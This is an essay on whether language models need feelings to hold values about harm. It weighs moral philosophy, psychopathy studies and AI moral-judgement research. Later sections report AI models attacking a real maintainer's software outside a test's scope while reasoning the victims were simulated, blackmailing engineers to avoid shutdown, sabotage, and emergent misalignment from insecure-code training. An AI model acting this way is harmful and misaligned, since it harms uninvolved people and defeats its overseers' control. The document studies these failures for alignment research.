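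A language model may feel no pain. A rationalist can answer that it doesn't need to in order to care about harm, as long as it understands that people in pain have a reason to want it to stop, and that there is no ground for counting one person's pain and ignoring another's. Hume would reply that someone could accept all this and still do nothing. This reply is less convincing for a trained system, because training can link a conclusion directly to an action. Hume himself allowed for "calm passions", such as a general kindness towards children, which guide conduct but are felt so faintly that people mistake them for reason. A trained disposition to prevent harm might guide a system's conduct in the same way, whether or not the system feels anything.

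In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett compared autistic people with psychopaths. She took both groups to have impaired empathy, in the sense of imaginatively sharing another person's point of view. Yet many autistic people are highly conscientious. They worry about having hurt someone, work hard to understand what others need and object when people apply rules inconsistently. Psychopaths generally do none of this. Kennett concluded that empathy can't be what makes someone a moral agent, and that a concern to act for good reasons, much as Kant described, is a better candidate.

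Others have replied that "empathy" covers two different abilities. Autistic people often find it hard to work out what someone is thinking but may be very upset to see that person in distress, whereas psychopaths may understand what others are thinking and remain unmoved by their distress. Blair, Marsh and Finger (2006), in *Neuro-cognitive systems involved in morality*, likewise argue that basic moral attitudes depend on emotion and can develop without the ability to work out what others are thinking. If they are right, autism shows that morality doesn't require this ability, but leaves open whether it requires feeling. Autistic people also feel pain and fear, so they can't show what a system with no feelings could do.

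Another argument for morality without feeling is that people learn much of their morality through language. Much of what a nurse knows about treating patients decently comes from instruction, other people's stories and arguments about difficult cases, all of which people write down. Heylighen denies that language models feel anything, but he thinks they absorb human values from such writing. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly continue with something like "morally wrong", because that is how people write. He concludes that a model can't learn to predict human arguments without learning the values that guide them.

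Heylighen assumes that authors mostly describe acceptable conduct, but novels, court reports and online forums contain plenty of threats and cruelty, and a model that predicts them well must be able to produce them. An early version of Claude did sometimes resort to blackmail. Completing a sentence about murder also shows only that a model can state a moral judgement. Heylighen's argument still undermines the last step of the case against models, because it describes how a system could acquire detailed values without feelings. He calls these "acquired preferences" and thinks they lack the persistence and flexibility of values rooted in a living body.

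### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves shallow emotions, little guilt or empathy, and often antisocial behaviour. If understanding morality requires feeling for others, psychopaths should find it hard. If reason or instruction is enough, they could understand morality well and still behave badly.

To test whether caring about harm requires feeling, psychologists first used a task designed for children. By the age of three, children say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. James Blair (1995) gave the task to a small group of offenders and found that psychopaths did not reliably draw this distinction. Blair attributed this to a lack of empathy, which would leave them unable to see why a victim's suffering matters more than a broken rule.

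But Levy (2013) points out in *Psychopaths and blame* that the psychopaths' mistakes were unexpected. They said that nearly everything was wrong, no matter who permitted it. If they saw morality as a set of arbitrary rules, they should have said that hitting was acceptable when someone in authority permitted it. Blair suggested that the prisoners were trying to look reformed in the hope of early release.

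To remove that incentive, Aharoni and colleagues told 109 offenders that half the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules (*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, 2012). Offenders with higher overall psychopathy scores were no worse at picking out those acts. IQ did predict performance and, according to Levy, explained 54% of the variation. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

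Levy objects that the new format also changed the question. Blair had asked offenders what they thought was wrong, whereas Aharoni and colleagues asked what most people would think. An anthropologist can predict which acts a community will condemn without sharing its morality. Xu and colleagues similarly asked chatbots what "human beings" experience. Good answers in both studies show knowledge of other people's judgements, which may be all that a psychopath or a model has.

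Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no criminal record. In each dilemma, participants said whether they would carry out a harmful act that had some benefit, usually for other people. All three groups were more willing to cause harm indirectly, such as by flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley, than to push someone to his death. The groups' answers did not differ significantly, although the psychopaths' levels of the stress hormone cortisol did not rise under pressure as the other men's did.

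The title claims more than these results support. With groups of 14 and 35, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a moderate one. On four of the eleven dilemmas in which direct harm to one person would help others, psychopaths said yes 20 to 40 percentage points more often. Such dilemmas are also a poor test of whether someone knows that hurting people is wrong, because reasonable people disagree about them. Cima and colleagues inferred the psychopaths' indifference from their crimes and emotional profiles and did not measure it.

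Later work mostly suggests that psychopathy is linked to only small differences in moral judgement. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis that found only a weak relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that psychopathy affects what people would do, but not what they consider acceptable. But *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study in which psychopathy seemed to affect both people's own standards and their understanding of what society condemns.

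Psychopaths seem able to recognise most moral wrongs, as rationalists would expect, but are much less moved by them, as sentimentalists would expect. This doesn't settle the dispute, because a rationalist can argue that psychopaths also reason badly about their own long-term interests, and a sentimentalist can argue, as Levy does, that knowing how people use the word "wrong" is not the same as believing that something is wrong.

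The evidence counts against the idea that a vulnerable body produces concern for others. Psychopaths get hungry and tired and can die, yet this doesn't make them kind. Needing energy didn't make Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents kind either. A lack of feeling also doesn't make a language model a psychopath. Psychopaths often hurt people to get something they want, and a system without appetites would lack many of those motives. It would also lack the pity that stops most people from hurting others, so its conduct would depend on whatever else guides it. In Claude, emotion vectors can influence conduct, so a state that has the effects of an emotion may be enough to guide its conduct, whether or not the model feels it.

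### Strangers and unfamiliar suffering

Feeling could still matter most where nobody has supplied a rule. Suppose a man with dementia flinches whenever a certain song comes on. No guideline mentions the song, but his distress bothers his care worker, so she looks for the cause and turns the song off. A system without feelings would have to notice the flinch, interpret it and connect it with a general aim of preventing distress. It might do all three, but it could fail at any of them.

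One result from the study by Aharoni and colleagues slightly supports the view that feeling helps here. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict performance, but offenders with more severe emotional deficits did somewhat worse. Levy suggests that people first sort acts by what they know of others' opinions, and rely on their own reactions when they don't know enough. But the task used ordinary acts, so this result is at best indirect evidence about unfamiliar harms.

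Feeling also distorts concern. Hume noted that we sympathise more with acquaintances and people near us than with strangers and foreigners, and thought that moral judgement had to correct for this by taking a more general point of view. In an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues (1995), participants heard an interview with a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for treatment. Those who were asked to imagine how she felt were much more likely to move her up the list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more. Prinz, though a sentimentalist, has argued that empathy is too partial to be a good basis for morality.

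Many of the largest extensions of moral concern have relied on argument to overcome this partiality. When Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question about animals was whether they could suffer, he was asking readers to apply a principle they already accepted to creatures many of them felt little for. A language model could apply the same principle to a fish or a distant stranger without first overcoming indifference. But it learns from text by people who write far more about their own families, countries and pets than about fish, so it may pick up their favouritism even if it has none of the feelings behind it.

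## How values about harm and care carry over to new situations

Suppose a removals firm uses a language model to schedule its crews. A foreman sends it this note: "Piano now on second floor. Dave's thumbnail caught on the banister and bent right back. He carried on. Free for the 3 o'clock." The 3 o'clock job is to move another piano. The note doesn't mention pain, and nobody asks the model about Dave's thumb.

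The model could fail Dave in three ways. It might not recognise that the injury hurts and that gripping a piano would make it worse. It might recognise this, and say so if asked, but still assign him the second piano because its task is to fill the schedule. Or training might have taught it to look after people who describe their injuries in a chat, but that concern might not carry over to planning work, where the injured person is only a name in a note.

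A lack of bodily experience could plausibly cause the failure to recognise harm. It is less obvious how it would cause the other two failures, unless Hume was right that only a feeling can turn knowledge of harm into action.

### High correlations and new cases

Early evidence on recognition looked strong. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion et al., 2023) reports a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 scenarios and people's average ratings.

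A correlation this high is easier to reach when the scenarios range from kindness to murder. Suppose each of the model's ratings equals the human average plus an unrelated error. If human ratings have a standard deviation of $\sigma_h$ across scenarios and the errors have one of $\sigma_e$, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_h}{\sqrt{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_e^2}}.$$

A correlation of 0.95 then implies errors about a third as large as the spread of the human ratings. New cases often require finer distinctions, such as those between minor wrongs at work. If the ratings varied only a third as much because the scenarios were this similar, errors of the same size would give a correlation of 0.71.

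In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested another weakness. They changed the meaning of scenarios like Dillion's by changing a word or two. For example, cutting off an elder's beard to shame him became cutting it off to shave him. People's ratings changed a good deal, but GPT-4's hardly changed. A model that judges scenarios by their resemblance to familiar ones will do well on published examples but badly on a new case that resembles a familiar one with a different meaning. It could misjudge the note about Dave this way, because the note looks like thousands of routine job notes.

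GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models can be more sensitive to detail, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations were to the dose of Tylenol.

### A bias towards doing nothing

In many dilemmas the harm is obvious and the hard part is deciding whether to step in. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models' decisions and advice with people's. Their first study used 22 realistic dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and on these the models were more altruistic than people. In others, breaking a moral rule would produce a better result overall, and the models usually favoured inaction, more strongly than people did. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to treat harm one allows as more acceptable than harm one causes.

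A second study found that every model it tested except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", whatever the question. If one user asks "Should I report my colleague?" and another asks "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", such a model may answer "no" to both and so give them opposite advice.

Researchers can separate these biases by asking about each dilemma in both forms. Let $q_{\text{yes}}$ be how often the model favours acting when that requires a "yes", and $q_{\text{no}}$ how often it does so when that requires a "no". Then

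$$\text{support for acting} = \frac{q_{\text{yes}} + q_{\text{no}}}{2}, \qquad \text{pull towards "no"} = \frac{q_{\text{no}} - q_{\text{yes}}}{2}.$$

Suppose the model supports acting 20% of the time under one wording and 60% under the other. It then supports acting 40% of the time overall, and the wording moves its answer by 20 percentage points in either direction. If people support acting 55% of the time under both wordings, the model has an omission bias of 15 points relative to them, as well as a preference for "no". More recently, *OMIT the Action* (2026) attempted to measure omission bias independently of framing.

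Both biases also appeared in more natural dilemmas that Cheung and colleagues adapted from Reddit posts. People showed neither bias in these dilemmas, according to PsyPost. In a final study, the researchers compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that the biases probably come from fine-tuning models as chatbots. This may be because developers train assistants to avoid recommending anything harmful, and advice to do nothing rarely looks harmful.

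This is evidence against attributing the biases to a lack of bodily experience, since neither the untuned model nor the tuned one has a body. It also matters for Dave, because leaving the schedule unchanged counts as doing nothing.

### Whose suffering counts

Models' choices in ethical dilemmas can also depend on who gets hurt. In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine models, changing protected attributes of the people involved, such as race or gender. All nine models favoured some groups over others, but the favoured groups varied with the model and the situation.

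Animals are a harder test, because people disagree about how much animals' suffering matters. *What do Large Language Models Say About Animals?* (Kanepajs et al., 2025) tested models on 2,500 questions that combined 50 kinds of animal with 50 ethical situations, and on another 1,850 questions from Reddit. A second model judged whether each answer made harm to animals more or less likely. The results differed by model and by kind of animal.

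*Speciesism in AI* (2025), by Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, separates recognition from judgement more clearly. The models tested reliably identified statements that discriminated against animals, but seldom condemned them. When asked to write texts, they often justified harm to farmed animals but refused to do the same for other animals. In some choices between humans and animals, mental capacity seemed to affect the models' answers more than species did. The models showed no clear preference when the human and the animal had equal capacities, and tended to favour the animal when it was more capable.

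A model's lack of a body doesn't easily explain why it treats farmed animals differently from other animals, since people have bodies and make the same distinction. A model also shares no more bodily experience with a dog than with a pig. Pigs aren't rare in text, but people write about them largely as food and livestock and about dogs as companions, so text contains far more concern for an injured dog than for an injured pig.

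These tests don't show how a model would treat a creature that people seldom discuss in moral terms, such as a shrimp. The model might reason from a general principle about suffering, or treat the shrimp as seafood because most text describes it that way. To find out, researchers could describe an invented animal and vary whether its nerves and reactions to injury are like a pig's or a sponge's, and whether people eat it or keep it as a pet. The model's responses should depend mainly on the nerves and reactions if it is extending a principle, and on whether people eat the animal if it is imitating human attitudes.

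### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

The clearest evidence of a gap between recognising harm and avoiding it comes from an accident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

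The model had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have prevented the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its earlier work with a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They either let the model continue, with another program simulating the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

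With about four added statements, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But even with all 16 statements, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

The explicit ban stopped most of the attacks, but the facts that made an attack wrong didn't stop any. This matters because a model in a new situation is likely to have facts about who could get hurt but no explicit ban that covers the case.

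Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models, all from Anthropic.

The models' written reasoning suggests that the knowledge failed to guide them in two ways. Often it was missing from the reasoning, much as emotions were seldom mentioned in the models' property lists. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In other cases, the models explained the harm away. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human programmer who uses such assistants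 would have the same file.

Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. All of them supported the conclusion that he was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model did. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. If so, Mythos 5 differs from a person with no concern for victims, who wouldn't need to argue that they were unreal. Its values seem to have had more influence on its justification for the attack than on its decision to attack.

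Anthropic has reported similar problems in its own tests, including four incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access but a mistake had connected it to the real internet. Claude had some reason to think its targets were simulated, but according to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic also found that Mythos 5's reasoning was skewed too far towards that conclusion.

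### What low attack rates can hide

To see how common this behaviour is, AISI gave eight models 100 invented cybersecurity tasks, again with simulated results. Each task named a permitted target, and the researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone else.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason models gave for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
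| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up after reasoning that the attack would be difficult, so a later version that can carry out such attacks easily may not score as well. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task.

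Even this doesn't establish that Opus 5.5 has better values. The newer Anthropic models raised the possibility that the task was a test of their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have behaved better because they cared more about the maintainers or because they noticed the test. GPT-6 Astra's figure is uncertain for a related reason, since it described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of runs.

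Neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 has a body, so having one can't explain why Mythos 5.1 did better. The harm in these tasks also had little to do with sensation. Someone who had never felt pain could still understand why it is wrong to sabotage a stranger's software. The results therefore do little to show that a grounding gap leads to harmful conduct, but they are good evidence that a model's answers about harm can't replace tests of its behavior.

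### When training transfers

A model can also learn a value but apply it only in situations like those it was trained on. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied which kinds of training generalize better.

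In earlier fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers tested how often a model would commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and averaged the three rates. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4 after different kinds of further training.

| Further training | Tokens | Gave in to temptation |
|---|---|---|
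| None | – | 22% |
| Similar temptations, resisted | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar temptations, resisted with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the second and third rows, every example showed an assistant resisting temptation. To make the third set, the researchers told the model that wrote the examples to think carefully about ethics, honesty or the limits of its authority, then deleted those instructions before training. The new answers discussed why the harmful option was wrong, while the earlier ones often just ignored it. The assistant resisted in both sets, so the large difference must come from something else in the answers. Kutasov and colleagues attribute it to the reasoning, though the answers may also have improved in other ways.

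The last row is the most relevant to unfamiliar situations. In its training examples, the model only gives chat advice to a user facing a dilemma, while in the test the model faces the dilemma itself and can take actions such as sending emails. Training on the advice examples worked as well as 28 times as much training on temptations like those in the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader check for misconduct.

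The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, and a large number of well-meaning answers evidently wasn't enough. As a last step, Claude had rewritten each answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution (a document about how Claude should act and why) in view. Without that step, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no training.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of only two released models trained on temptations similar to those in the blackmail test. Its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the broader methods. The blackmail test alone would have missed this misbehavior.

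### Whose values the model learns

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Few of these documents and stories resembled the tests, but training on a large, carefully made set of them reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit persisted through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well.

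In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model in an unfamiliar scenario may treat it as the start of a dramatic story and act like an AI in fiction, where machines often turn on people. If so, training on stories about kinder machines might help by changing that expectation. After this training, however, models still gave different answers to "What do you think?" and "What does Claude think?", so they had not fully adopted the values they had learned to describe. If a removals firm calls its planner "Max", Claude might show less concern for Dave than if the firm kept the original name.

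In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI trained a model on documents that portray either aligned or misaligned AI. This training took place after the model had learned to predict general text but before it learned to be an assistant, a stage called midtraining. The misaligned documents made the model worse on tests close to their subject, but this effect tended to disappear once the model learned to reason. In realistic conversations and tasks, the two kinds of document led to about the same behaviour.

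The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so the results don't contradict each other directly. Kutasov and colleagues found that larger sets of documents worked better and that quality mattered a great deal, so differences in size or quality could explain why one set had a lasting effect and another did not. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced those failures on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large, which is further evidence that transfer is possible.

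### Narrow training with broad effects

Bad values learned in a narrow task can spread to unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. The examples contained no discussion of ethics. Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of unrelated questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The misaligned answers included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans.

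In an important control, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. Training on these examples did not make the model broadly misaligned, so the code itself can't have been the cause. The two sets of examples differed in what they implied about the assistant, which deceived its user in the original set and did as its user asked in the control.

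*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites several later studies with similar results, including one that used individually harmless biographical facts as training data.

The model in Betley's study extended hostility from code to questions about humanity, and it presumably didn't need to feel hostile to do so. This complicates the claim that a system without feelings can't carry values into unfamiliar situations. If malice can generalise this way, a lack of feeling isn't enough to explain why kindness sometimes doesn't. The effects of training may spread further when it changes the sort of character the model plays, and less far when it teaches a response to one recognisable situation. That would explain the results for both insecure code and advice to users, but none of these studies tests it against other explanations.

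Kutasov and colleagues tested models for blackmail, sabotage and false accusations, which people explicitly condemn. The study did not test whether a model notices suffering that nobody mentions. Training in ethical reasoning may help less with that, because a model can't reason about someone's pain if it doesn't notice it.

### What an unnamed injury could reveal

The link between a grounding gap and moral generalisation is untested. These studies of moral behaviour did not measure how closely the models' sensory or bodily concepts resemble people's, and the studies of those concepts did not test how models treat people in new situations. The example of Dave's thumb illustrates what a test would have to separate.

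Suppose a model rates the pain of a bent-back thumbnail much lower than people do. On a grounding account, this is because people use their own nerves and fingertips to imagine the injury, while the model has only descriptions. On a rarity account, it is because too few texts describe the pain of such injuries, and a text-trained model could judge it well if it had read more of them. Both accounts predict that the model will do well if the text says the injured person screamed, so their predictions can differ only when the text leaves the pain out.

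The table shows four cases in which a note describes a harm but not the victim's reaction. The judgements about how much text exists are assumptions that researchers would have to check.

| Harm | Descriptions of how bad it is | How most people judge it | Rarity account predicts | Grounding account predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A kidney stone | Common | From what others say | Accurate | Accurate |
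| A thumbnail bent back | Common | From their own body | Accurate | Too low |
| A clothes-brush bristle under a nail | Rare | From their own body | Unreliable | Too low |
| A violin maker's seasoned wood used as firewood | Rare | From facts about her work | Unreliable | Accurate |

The thumbnail and the violin maker's wood are the useful cases because the accounts differ on them. The direction of the errors would also help distinguish the accounts. A model that has read little about an injury may judge it by the nearest familiar one, which could be more or less painful, so rarity should lead to both overestimates and underestimates. A lack of bodily feeling should lead mostly to underestimates, like those made by the patients who couldn't feel pain when they judged the accident videos.

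With many such harms, researchers could estimate both influences at once. Let $|e_i|$ be the size of the model's error on harm $i$, $R_i$ how rare descriptions of its severity are in the training data, and $B_i$ how much people say they relied on their own bodily experience to judge it. They would then fit

$$|e_i| = \beta_0 + \beta_R R_i + \beta_B B_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The rarity account expects $\beta_R$ to be positive and $\beta_B$ to be about zero. The grounding account expects $\beta_B$ to be positive even among harms that people describe equally often. Researchers could count descriptions for an open model such as OLMo, whose developer publishes its training data.

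The main difficulty is that people seldom describe sensations everyone knows, so $R$ and $B$ will tend to rise together. If they correlate at 0.8, the variance of each estimated influence grows by a factor of $1/(1-0.8^2) \approx 2.8$, so the study would need nearly three times as many harms to be as precise as it would be if they were unrelated. Also, a broader form of the grounding account holds that all feelings depend on the body. It might predict that a model would underestimate the violin maker's loss as well, in which case the fourth row would no longer distinguish the two accounts.

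Care and pain directions inside the model could help locate an error. But the pain direction responds mainly to harm aimed at whoever speaks next, and Dave isn't part of the conversation, so a weak response to his thumb injury wouldn't show that the model had missed it.

To test whether any of this affects what the model does, researchers would need to have it plan the afternoon before asking about the thumb. If it assigned Dave the piano and later rated the injury as very painful, the failure would resemble the one AISI found, and neither account would explain it. If it assigned him the piano and rated the pain too low, researchers could correct the rating by adding a sentence about how much such injuries hurt. A change of plan would then suggest that missing information had caused the failure.

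A training experiment could test the link more generally. Researchers could tune one copy of a model on human sensory and bodily ratings, as Wu and colleagues did, and another on the same ratings shuffled among the words, then give both copies hundreds of notes like the foreman's. If the first copy spared injured workers more often, better information about bodily experience would have improved its conduct. The experiment would not show whether having bodily experience would improve that conduct further, since both copies would have learned about thumbs only from words and numbers.
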